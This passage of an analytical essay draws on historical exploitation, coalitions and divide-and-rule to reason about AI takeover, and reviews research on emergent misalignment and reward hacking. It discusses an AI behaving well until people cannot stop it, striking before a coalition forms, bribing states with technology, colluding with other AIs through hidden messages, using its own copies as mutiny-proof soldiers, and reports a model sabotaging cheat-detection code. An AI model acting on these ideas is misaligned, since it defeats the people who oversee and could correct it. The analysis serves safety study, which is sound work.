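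The Java study compares parts of Java that were all under Dutch rule, so it doesn't show how Java would have done without the Dutch, or that the forced cultivators gained. It is clearer that the Dutch gained. Historians estimate that forced cultivation, at its height, supplied about a third of the Dutch government's revenue. The Dutch phased it out from 1870, largely because of opposition at home and pressure to open Java to private planters.

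### Extractive institutions and poor countries

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson have made the best-known general argument that colonial extraction keeps countries poor. They define extractive institutions as arrangements that let a small group take from everyone else, with few limits on its power and little security for other people's property. Testing whether such institutions cause poverty is hard, because being rich may itself lead countries to develop better ones.

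*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) tried to isolate the effect of institutions on income using historical death rates among Europeans in 64 former colonies. Where Europeans died quickly, few settled, and the colonisers set up governments mainly to extract wealth. Where they survived, they settled and demanded rights for themselves. The estimated effect of institutions was very large, though the method is valid only if those early death rates affect incomes today solely through institutions. A second paper by the same economists, in 2002, found that the former colonies that were most prosperous in 1500, judging by their towns and population density, tend to be among the poorest now. It suggested that Europeans set up extractive institutions where there was more to take and more people to force to work.

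David Albouy challenged the data in 2012, pointing out that 36 of the 64 countries had been given death rates from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on campaign, who die at much higher rates, with soldiers in barracks, labourers and bishops. When he corrected for this, the link between death rates and institutions became too weak to support reliable estimates. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that he had discarded too much of the evidence, and that the result held if they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates. Edward Glaeser and others had objected in 2004 that settlers also brought education, so the death rates might reflect the effect of schooling.

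Dell's study supports the thesis without relying on these death rates, although it covers only one institution in one region. The Java study is a reason not to assume that extraction always has the same effect on later growth.

Even if the thesis is right, it concerns the prosperity of the country, not the success of its rulers. A ruler who takes half of an output of 40 gets 20, twice as much as one who takes a tenth of an output of 100. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that extractive institutions survive because the people in power benefit from them and may fear that growth would strengthen their opponents. Their work therefore implies that exploitation can be disastrous for a country and still benefit those who run it.

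### What conquerors gained

A conqueror of an industrial country depends on the skills of people who probably hate him. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied whether this makes conquest unprofitable. His cases were Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of western Europe in the Second, the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He concluded that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit. An industrial society produces far more than its people need to survive. Its people also depend on wages, rations and transport that an occupier can control, so most of them go back to work.

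Nazi Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the German occupation. This was much more than the troops cost, and the Germans used the surplus to buy French goods. In the Ruhr, resistance delayed the occupiers' gains but did not prevent them. German workers and officials refused to cooperate when French and Belgian troops arrived to collect coal owed as reparations. The German government printed money to support the resistance but had to abandon the campaign after about eight months, and the mine owners then agreed to deliver coal.

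The Soviet case fits the self-defeating pattern better. The Soviet Union stripped factories from eastern Germany after 1945, but it later sold oil and raw materials to its satellites on generous terms. Some economists believe that the empire had become a burden by the 1980s. The planned economies that the Soviet Union had imposed on its satellites also limited their output.

Liberman mainly asks whether an occupation yields more than it costs to run. A full account of the conqueror's gains and losses would also include the cost of winning the territory and of any war to keep it. Germany and Japan gained a great deal from their occupations while they lasted, but the policy as a whole was a catastrophe for them because they lost everything they had conquered to coalitions that formed against them.

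Stephen Brooks accepts that conquest could be profitable in the past but argues that it has become less so. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), he points out that a single product may now depend on factories in many countries. A conqueror who seized one of these factories might lose access to the parts, customers and foreign investment that made it valuable. Advanced economies also rely on innovation, which tends to suffer when an occupier controls what people may say and do and the most skilled try to leave.

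Brooks limits this argument to the most economically advanced countries. It applies little where the wealth is oil or minerals, which a conqueror can extract without much help from the population. He also had to infer the losses from how companies organise production, because nobody had conquered a modern economy of this kind. If he is right that conquest is unprofitable because the conqueror needs the victims' knowledge, they are protected only to the extent that the conqueror needs it. An AI system that could do the research itself would lose much less by driving the researchers away.

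### How long they lasted and who paid

| Exploiter | Lasted | What ended it | Who was left with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American slaveholders | Over 200 years | Defeat in war | Freed people, who got no land; slaveholders, for about a generation |
| Spain, through the mita | 239 years | Depleted silver | Mita districts, at least until 2001 |
| Congo rubber companies | 14 years | Depleted rubber and foreign condemnation | People in the concessions, at least until 2014 |
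| The Netherlands, through forced sugar growing | About 40 years | Political change at home | The forced cultivators |
| Nazi Germany in western Europe | 4–5 years | Defeat in war | The occupied countries and Germany |
| Soviet Union in eastern Europe | About 44 years | Soviet refusal to keep using force, and popular revolt | Eastern Europe, and arguably the Soviet Union |

Depletion is the clearest case of exploitation destroying its own source of income, but it did not necessarily leave the exploiter worse off. Silver would have run out under free miners too, and the rubber companies were rich when they left. Exploiters' heaviest losses came from military defeat. Exploitation helped cause some of those wars, but the defeats happened because an outsider was strong enough to win. An exploiter that no outsider could defeat would have avoided the losses that ruined the slaveholders and Nazi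 Germany.

We can't infer from these cases how often exploitation benefits the exploiter, because historians study exploiters that were large enough to leave records, and those that failed early are easier to overlook. Most of the cases also ended long ago, which makes it easy to forget how secure the exploiters seemed at the time.

In most of these cases, though, the gains and losses fell on different people. The victims suffered immediately, and in Peru and the Congo their descendants were still worse off generations later. Even among exploiters, the loss fell mainly on whoever still owned the asset when it lost its value. A planter who bought a slave in 1859 lost the whole purchase price in 1865, but the seller kept the money if he had moved it north.

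## Coalitions of the weak and balancing by rivals

Nazi Germany lost everything it had conquered because the countries fighting it were together stronger than it was. Exploitation gives its victims a common interest in stopping the exploiter, and it gives the exploiter's rivals a reason to help them, since the rivals may be next. An exploiter that is weaker than everyone else combined should therefore expect to lose in the end.

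This argument holds only if the others notice the danger in time to act, can coordinate, each find joining worthwhile, and are strong enough together. The third condition is harder to meet in a large group. Suppose each of a tyrant's subjects would gain 100 from the end of his rule and lose 5 by joining a revolt. In a band of ten people, one more rebel might raise the chance of success by ten percentage points. That is an expected gain of 10 for the rebel, so joining is worthwhile. In a city of 10,000, one more rebel might raise the chance by a hundredth of a point, an expected gain of only 0.01, so everyone does better by staying at home and hoping that others will fight. Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* is about this problem.

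### How foraging bands control bullies

The best evidence that the weak can control the strong comes from groups small enough to avoid most of this problem. Chimpanzees and people in most farming societies live in hierarchies, but among foragers who move camp often and store little food, usually no adult man can give orders to the others. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, thought that group members maintain this equality deliberately, by jointly dominating anyone who tries to dominate them. He argued that it is not just a by-product of how foragers live, because it occurs in many different environments and kinds of society.

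Group members usually begin with gossip and ridicule. If a would-be leader persists, they ignore his orders or move away from him, and in extreme cases they kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how a !Kung community in the Kalahari executed a man named /Twi, who had killed three people. They ambushed him in daylight, and all the men shot him with poisoned arrows. When he was dead, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

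Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, gave weapons and language an important role in coalitions of the weak. Subordinate chimpanzees sometimes unite against a powerful male, but they have to fight him at close quarters. A man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man from a distance or while he sleeps. Language lets people discover, out of a bully's hearing, that they all resent him, and then agree on a plan. Boehm expected equality "wherever people live in small, locally autonomous social and economic groups" (quoted in *The Inverted Pyramid*, a 2011 blog review of the book).

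Critics doubt that this describes most of human history. In 2022 Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that recent foragers are a poor guide to earlier ones, some of whom probably lived in larger, more settled and less equal societies. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America, who stored large quantities of salmon, had hereditary nobles and slaves. Deliberate resistance is also hard to separate from circumstances that make domination difficult anyway, such as people having little to steal and being able to leave. And much of the equality Boehm described was among men. Women in some of these groups had good reason to unite against men who dominated them, but often didn't manage it.

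Still, the killing of /Twi is a clear case of a coalition stopping a man nobody wanted to face alone. It worked because he was as vulnerable to an arrow as anyone else and had no guards. Rulers with granaries could hire guards, and most of them ruled groups too large to agree on an ambush. An AI system with copies in several countries would be even harder to ambush, because it would have no single body to attack and would not need to sleep.

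### Rising powers and their neighbours

Because states have armies and are few enough to know one another, many scholars of international relations have expected them to do what Boehm's foragers do. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the others, they balance against it by forming alliances, building up their own forces and copying whatever made it strong. European coalitions balanced against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

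In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested the theory outside modern Europe with eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the same cases at greater length. The cases include the Assyrian Empire, Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after European contact, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

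Kaufman and colleagues counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. Joining that state to defeat a local enemy did not count. They found that one power usually came to dominate. Balancing sometimes worked, at least for a while. The Greek cities repelled Persia's invasion in 480–479 BC, partly because Persia had to cross the sea.

Wohlforth and his colleagues pointed out that their choice of cases could not affect their main conclusion, because a single counterexample refutes a theory that claims to hold everywhere. That is correct, but we still can't use the eight cases to estimate how often coalitions succeed. That would require a representative sample of rising powers, including those that neighbours stopped so early that few records of them survive.

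The Chinese case shows several ways balancing can fail. In the fourth century BC the state of Wei attacked Zhao and later Han, and each time the state of Qi came to the victim's aid and defeated Wei. Qi then grew threatening, and in 284 BC a coalition invaded it. Qin, a member of that coalition, had conquered all the others by 221 BC. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* asks why states that had checked Wei and Qi failed to check Qin. Part of the answer must be that they had helped Qin remove Qi as a rival.

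In her chapter on China for Kaufman and colleagues, Victoria Hui emphasises how Qin prevented a lasting coalition. An ambitious state can offer separate deals to some opponents, bribe officials in others, and reform its own government to raise more soldiers and taxes. Its rivals could copy the reforms, but powerful people in those states may block any change that would reduce their wealth or influence.

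Other states may also fail to resist even when nobody bribes them. A distant state can leave the fighting to those on the frontier, which scholars call buck-passing. A weak neighbour may submit because it expects to lose. Some states join the stronger side because they want a share of the spoils, as Schweller (1994) described in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. If several states look ambitious, nobody can be sure which one to oppose.

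Wohlforth and his colleagues concluded that domination was most likely when the leading state could govern its conquests well enough to gain strength from them, and when no new powers entered from outside. Suppose a state with a strength of 30 faces five others with 14 each. Together, the five are stronger, with 70. But if the leading state defeats them one at a time and gains 7 from each, after two conquests it has 44 and the remaining three have only 42 combined.

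Korea and Vietnam saw no need for a coalition against China and accepted a lower rank for centuries. In his chapter on East Asia, David Kang attributes the stability of this arrangement partly to trade and shared ideas about rank. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Jack Levy and William Thompson find that states balanced against dominant land powers in Europe but tended not to balance against the leading sea powers, which cared more about access to markets than about taking territory. States seem to respond to the threat they see, and a very powerful state may not look threatening.

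Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory, says in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the stronger forms of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, though a weaker form might be consistent with it. Under the weaker form, a growing power would create pressure to balance against it, but the balancing would not necessarily succeed. The history supports about the same limited conclusion for exploiters in general, who should expect opposition, though many can overcome it.

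### Treaties and battles in North America

Relations between Native Americans and settlers are evidence of what happens when the balance of strength shifts over a long period. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney treated each side as choosing between fighting over land and negotiating for it. War is expensive, so if both sides agree about who would win, both can do better by settling.

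Suppose the settlers and the tribe dispute land worth 100. The settlers have a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 15. On average, war would leave the settlers with 45 and the tribe with 25, after costs, so both would do better with a settlement that gives the settlers between 45 and 75. Now suppose the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90% and the cost of war to each side falls to 5. The settlers will now demand at least 85, and the tribe will accept as little as 5. A peaceful settlement can therefore be almost as bad for the weaker side as defeat.

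Treaties generally outnumbered battles in the first decades of the nineteenth century, but battles later became much more common, with hundreds in both the 1860s and the 1870s. Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871. The difference in strength does not explain this shift by itself, because a weaker tribe could have accepted worse terms. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the shift to who paid for the fighting. Early settlers often had to risk their own lives in local militias. After the Mexican War of 1846–48, and even more after the Civil War, the United States had a larger standing army. Taxpayers across the country paid for it, so settlers who wanted land could have it taken at others' expense, and fighting could advance army officers' careers. Negotiation also became harder on the Plains, where a leader who signed a treaty often couldn't bind every band, and the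 federal government often failed to keep settlers off land it had promised to leave alone.

Many treaties were a form of exploitation because the weaker party could not safely refuse them, so the number of treaties is a poor measure of how well the stronger side behaved. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authorisation from the Cherokee government, signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the Southeast. The United States then used the treaty to justify a forced march west on which thousands died.

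Alliances among Native nations and rivalry among stronger powers both slowed settlers' advance in North America, but neither lasted. Native nations had more bargaining power while European empires competed for their help. The Iroquois dealt with both France and Britain for decades, until France gave up its mainland territory in 1763. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a broad alliance against American expansion and fought beside the British in the War of 1812, but he died in battle in 1813, and Britain then made a peace that gave its Native allies little protection. After that, no strong rival of the United States had much reason to help Native nations.

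### Divide and rule

A ruler can stop opponents from forming a coalition without fighting them, and sometimes without paying anything. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explained how in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), which models rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who robbed Zaire for more than 30 years.

The ruler takes money from two groups, which can remove him only if they act together. If one group calls for his removal, he can respond before the other decides whether to join. He raises taxes on the challengers and offers the money to the other group. If the bribe is large enough, the other group refuses to join, and the challengers end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Both groups can foresee this, so neither challenges him, and he never has to pay the bribe.

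Here is a simple version with numbers. The ruler takes 10 a year from each group. If group A revolts, he can cancel group B's tax for that year and give it the 10 he takes from A, a gain of 20. If B joins the revolt instead, it keeps an extra 10 every year, worth 10/(1 − δ) today. The bribe therefore works if

20 ≥ 10/(1 − δ),

which means that B's discount factor is at most 0.5. If the ruler also gets 30 a year from mines or foreign aid, he can offer 50, and the bribe works at any discount factor up to 0.8. Acemoglu and his co-authors likewise found that aid and natural resources help such rulers survive, and that short-sighted opponents are easier to divide.

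Adding victims can make a coalition easier to break. With ten groups paying 10 each, and no income from mines or aid, the ruler has 100 to offer. If removing him takes all ten groups, he needs to bribe only one, and the bribe works up to a discount factor of 0.9. If any six can remove him, he has to bribe five, so he can offer each only 20 and the limit falls back to 0.5. A coalition is safer from bribery if it can succeed without some of its members.

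The model assumes that the ruler can promise only this year's money. A promise of lasting favours would be worth more, but only if the favoured group believed he would keep it once the danger had passed. An AI system that could prove it would keep its promises could offer far more than Mobutu could. It might also have things it could easily give away, such as new medicines or military technology, and it could offer them first to the country or company that a coalition most needed.

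### Whether people could act in time

People currently have a large advantage over AI systems because they own and run the data centres. The company that hosts a system can switch it off without forming a coalition. Switching it off becomes harder if copies run in many places, if hospitals and banks depend on the system, or if its owner profits from what it does to others.

People may also have little time to organise against a dangerous AI. Suppose their combined ability to stop it is 100, and its ability to resist is 5 but doubles every year. After two years, its ability to resist has reached 20 and people agree that it is dangerous. If they take two more years to organise, it will have reached 80 and they can still stop it, but if they take three, it will have reached 160 and they will fail. The same danger exists whenever an AI's power grows faster than people can agree on what to do.

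A patient AI could lengthen the delay by treating people well until it no longer had to. Victims unite because someone has harmed them, so an AI that behaved well would give people no such reason to unite. They would have to balance against its power before it had done anything wrong. Leading sea powers are a discouraging precedent, because other states largely tolerated them so long as they seemed to want trade and not land. Companies and governments also have a strong reason to wait for someone else to restrict their most capable AI first, since each loses business or military strength if it restricts its own while others don't.

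Preparing to stop an AI could provoke it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model this danger in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). If people and the AI leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single encounter an AI that could foresee a coalition would want to strike before it was ready. The result depends on a surprise attack succeeding. An AI that expected its attack to fail would have more reason to keep the peace, which is an argument for preparing early to stop an AI.

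### Which side other AI systems would take

By the time an AI is too strong for people to stop by themselves, there may be other AIs that could help them. Suppose the strongest AI has a strength of 45, a second AI has 35 and people have 20, and any side with more than half the total wins. If the second AI helped the strongest rob people, it would then face a stronger AI with nobody left to help it. It therefore has a selfish reason to protect people instead, and together they have 55, which is enough to win.

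This protection disappears if the strongest AI has 55, the second 35 and people 10. The strongest can then beat the other two together, and the second AI might do best to join it early in the hope of good terms. Even when the alliance works, people take a risk. In the earlier example, once the strongest AI is defeated, people have 20 against the second AI's 35, and they may have helped it become dominant, as the Chinese states helped Qin.

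The LessWrong essay *Defect or Cooperate* considers whether AIs could keep one another in check. In its main example, ten equally strong AIs with incompatible goals each control a tenth of the available resources. One of them wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it tries to seize everything, it either gets all the resources or loses its own tenth. If it cooperates, it keeps its tenth unless another AI seizes everything. It should cooperate if its chance of keeping its tenth this way is at least ten times its chance of succeeding if it tries to seize everything.

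If the others have a 99% chance of defeating any defector, cooperation is better, because a 99% chance of a tenth is worth much more than a 1% chance of everything. At 90%, defection is slightly better. The break-even point is about 91%, so the AIs would need a very reliable way to detect and destroy a defector. A commenter on the essay objected that nobody had explained how the AIs would do this, and remained unconvinced after reading the rest of the series. An AI that valued a second tenth less than its first would be easier to deter, but a paperclip maximiser values each tenth equally.

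Even if the threat works, it only protects each AI's share from the other AIs. People benefit if some of the AIs care about them, or if at least one AI needs their help. Otherwise all ten AIs could cooperate to take what people have.

It therefore matters whether badly aligned AIs would be divided among themselves. One reason to expect division is that failed training can produce many different goals. An AI that wants all available matter for paperclips is a rival to one that wants it for something else. Partly aligned AIs might also find it easier to work together than badly aligned ones, because they share some concern for people, while badly aligned AIs might share only an enemy. People can also try to prevent alliances by using differently trained models to monitor each other, rewarding a model for reporting a conspiracy, and erasing a system's memory after each task.

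However, a common enemy can be enough to unite agents with incompatible aims. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and their quarrel became serious only after they had won. AIs with different goals might all benefit from escaping human control and leave dividing the gains until later. Their goals might also be similar, since developers use similar training methods and run many copies of the same model. Copies of a model share a goal if they all aim for the same change in the world, but they have more reason to compete if each aims for a high score for itself.

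AIs could also find it easier to bargain with each other than with people. They could exchange detailed offers in seconds and might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Powerful rivals have often settled their differences at the expense of people absent from the negotiations. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Such rivalries sometimes helped the weak, as the Iroquois found, but mainly while the weak had something to offer and the rivals could not agree.

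For AIs, agreement might depend on whether they can make binding promises. In the example with strengths of 45, 35 and 20, the second AI protects people because it can't trust the strongest to share the spoils. If the two AIs could read each other's code well enough to verify each other's goals, or could jointly build a successor that served both, the second would no longer need people as a counterweight. Today's large models are too opaque for such a deal. But people would be in a weak position if AIs learned to verify each other's promises before people could verify any AI's promises.

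## Trust and information inside an exploiting group

An exploiter may fail from within even if no outside coalition can stop it. Most exploiters are groups, and a group's members have to trust one another.

In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Thrasymachus claims that injustice pays best when it is complete, as when one city enslaves others. Socrates gets him to agree that a city, an army or a gang of thieves couldn't achieve anything if its members wronged one another. Socrates says that injustice causes hatred and division wherever it appears, whether in a city, between two people or within one person, who then can't act. He argues that when unjust men have managed to do something together, they must have had enough justice among them to keep from robbing each other too, and that completely unjust people would be "completely incapable of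 effective action".

Socrates is right that a gang of thieves falls apart if its members wrong one another, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because wronging strangers doesn't have the same effect. A gang that divides its loot fairly and robs only outsiders has all the justice his argument requires. John Locke, whom Shorey cites in a note, thought that outlaws keep rules of justice among themselves for convenience, and denied that this showed an inborn sense of justice.

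### Fair dealing among pirates

In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson describes how a real group of this kind, pirates, governed themselves. An early eighteenth-century pirate crew had about 80 men and no court to settle their quarrels. Leeson identifies two institutions that kept them together. The first was a division of power between two elected officers. The captain had full command in battle, while the quartermaster handed out food and loot and punished offenders. A crew could also vote its captain out, as Charles Vane's did in 1718 after he refused to attack a French warship. The second was a written set of rules that everyone accepted before sailing.

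Bartholomew Roberts's crew adopted such rules after one of his officers sailed off with his ship and a rich prize in 1719, while Roberts was away chasing another vessel. Under the new articles, the captain and quartermaster would each get two shares of the loot and an ordinary sailor one. A man crippled in service would get 800 dollars from the common fund, and anyone who defrauded the company would be marooned. The crew went on to capture hundreds of ships before the Royal Navy defeated them and killed Roberts in 1722. A court had 52 of them hanged. Many of these details come from *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), whose unknown author may have embellished some of the stories.

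The theft of the ship supports Plato, since a crew whose members robbed each other could not have lasted long. But the remedy was fair dealing within the crew, which made them better at robbing everyone else. The argument therefore shows only that exploiters who need one another must treat one another tolerably well. This protects outsiders only if robbing them leads crew members to rob each other, or if piracy attracts men who would rob anybody. Both seem plausible, but Roberts's articles kept theft within the crew in check for more than two years. His crew may also be unusual, since crews that failed early left fewer records.

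### What a feared ruler doesn't hear

Many exploiters treat their followers worse than Roberts did and rule them by fear. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a problem with this, which he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the more reason they have to claim to support him, and the less he can learn from what they tell him.

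Suppose 60 of a ruler's 100 officials are loyal and always praise him. If only 10 of the other 40 pretend to be loyal, 60 of the 70 who praise him are loyal, or 86%. If fear makes all 40 praise him, he hears praise from everyone and learns nothing about who is loyal. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore also buy loyalty, by paying supporters more than they could expect under anyone else. This is expensive, and the ruler can't easily tell who would have been loyal for less.

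Fear also distorts reports about ordinary facts. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged China's farms into huge communes and demanded record harvests. Local officials risked denunciation if they reported modest harvests, so they competed to exaggerate. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but later revised the figure to 200 million. If it had taken a quarter of the announced harvest, it would have taken 47% of the actual grain.

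The next year's harvest was only about 170 million tonnes. The state took nearly 40% of it and exported about 4 million tonnes. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy that summer, Mao dismissed him, which gave other officials a reason to keep quiet. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 million to 45 million. False reports were only part of the cause, since Mao also received some accurate ones but chose to believe that peasants were hiding grain.

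The famine was a catastrophe for the people Mao ruled, but he stayed in power until he died in 1976. He lost some influence for a few years and recovered it in the Cultural Revolution. A ruler can keep power despite very bad information if nobody is in a position to remove him.

Some rulers reduce the problem by letting other people check their officials. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argue that a free press helps a dictator find out which officials do their jobs badly. A dictator with plenty of oil needs good officials less, and they found that the media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially under dictatorships. An AI ruler could do without many reports by measuring harvests from satellite images. It would find it harder to learn things that people had not written down and were afraid to tell it.

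### An AI that can't trust its helpers

Mao's officials misled him because he needed them and they had interests of their own. An AI that set out to gather resources might have the same trouble with AIs it created to help it. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this could lead the first AI to restrain itself.

Gans imagines an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak without any loss to themselves, and nobody can form an alliance. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips starts out with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would soon be stronger than its creator. It would take everyone's resources for its own goal, including the paperclip AI's,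 so no paperclips would get made. A paperclip AI intelligent enough to foresee this would never switch the specialist on.

The paperclip AI could still create research AIs, because they would also have no power and would refuse to create a power-seeking AI for the same reason. It would then have to get its metal through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence could not make people worse off.

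The paperclip AI might try to avoid the problem by instead giving the specialist the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would use resources its creator wanted for paperclips to keep itself running and to gather more power in case it needed it.

Gans leaves open whether an AI could improve itself without becoming a different agent. If it could gain new abilities and still hold itself to its original goals, it would have no reason to avoid improving itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats the question as unsolved. Such an agent has no special access to its future self, which is another part of its environment, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would make a more intelligent successor trustworthy.

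Thompson's model of a superintelligent ruler is close to Olson's stationary bandit. In a footnote, he sets aside Gans's argument by assuming that the AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates. He chose this assumption to make his own case harder to prove, so it isn't evidence that Gans is wrong.

A more serious weakness is that the specialist in Gans's argument is certain to betray its creator. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 10 tonnes of paperclips alone, 1,000 tonnes with a loyal specialist, and none with a disloyal one. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. Companies build AI systems that they aren't sure they can control, and an AI might take a similar gamble.

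### Whether exploitative training spreads

Plato also claimed that injustice damages a single agent who practises it. People now make a similar claim about AI, that a system trained to exploit others will eventually turn on its owner. Some experimental evidence supports this claim, but not enough to establish it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave finished language models further training, called fine-tuning. In the training examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from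 the Qwen family.

How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team got a rate of 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they had produced interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein also replicated the effect on GPT-4o, where deception increased the most, by 23 percentage points.

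Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code paired with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class. Neither set of models became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The team suggested that a model learns something about malice only when the assistant's behaviour is hard to explain without it.

This matters for an owner who wants an AI to cheat other people. In the harmful examples, the assistant betrayed the user it was supposed to be helping. An AI that cheats outsiders on its owner's instructions behaves more like Roberts's pirates. A closer test would train a model to cheat outsiders on instruction, then measure whether it also cheated its owner.

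Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a case closer to the owner's in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse elsewhere at about the same time. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

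The effect shrank when the team prevented the cheating, used more varied safety training, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last method, called inoculation prompting, cut misaligned behaviour by 75–90% even though the model still cheated almost every time. An exploitative owner might therefore lower the risk of betrayal by telling the AI that he approves of the exploitation.

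### How well the remedies work

Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies can hide the problem without removing it. They asked their models the usual test questions, then asked them again with a cue that resembled the training examples, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
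|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered general questions normally, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior during training, left similar triggers. Some models misbehaved even when given an instruction that meant the opposite of the one used in training. The effect was weaker when a model trained on answers it had written itself, but it did not always disappear.

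These results count both for and against Plato. A model can confine its bad behaviour to certain situations and behave well in all others, which is what an exploitative owner would want. But the owner doesn't get to choose exactly which situations those are, and ordinary tests may not find them.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are more encouraging for such an owner. They trained 12 openly available models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after a model had already learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. However, larger models were more susceptible, which is a bad sign for an owner who wants the most capable AI. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent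 Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no run that learned the narrow task as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

Researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a malicious character already latent in the model, the model infers an intention from the examples, or the training process itself causes the spread. The best evidence for a latent character comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identifies a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity before any harmful training. Blocking these patterns during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no harmful training produced rates of up to 45.4%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects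 that such explanations rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

If the latent-character explanation is right, a skilled developer might be able to block the character and keep the exploitative skill. Exploitative training therefore puts the owner at risk, but harm to him is not inevitable. Most of these experiments also used models well behind the current best, and tested the models' statements more often than their actions.

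### Copies that trust each other

Gans's argument requires the creator and its helper to want different things. He says there is no control problem if their interests are the same. An AI could get a helper with the same interests by running another copy of itself, if it cared about some result in the world and not about its own score.

Using copies of one AI as followers could remove much of the difficulty that human exploiters have with theirs. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of betraying it. The chance that at least one betrays it is 64%. Now suppose the plotters are 20 copies of one AI, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would make it betray the plot. Each copy is as likely to betray the plot as each officer, but either all the copies would betray it or none would, so the chance of betrayal stays at 5%.

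Tyrants have often fallen when their soldiers stopped obeying. Romania's army changed sides on 22 December 1989, and the country's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was executed three days later. An AI that could use copies of itself as soldiers and informers would face much less risk of mutiny. Its informers would also have less reason to flatter it, though copies that misread the same evidence in the same way would all give it the same wrong answer.

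But copies with different instructions can behave differently. A few words in a prompt changed how Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved, so a copy that is loyal in its own situation can't assume that another copy will be loyal in a different one. It could check that the other copy's weights matched its own, but it would also need to know what the other had read and how that had affected it. If the copies kept learning from their separate work, their weights would differ too, and each would have to decide how far to trust the others.

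## Treating the weak well as insurance against stronger agents

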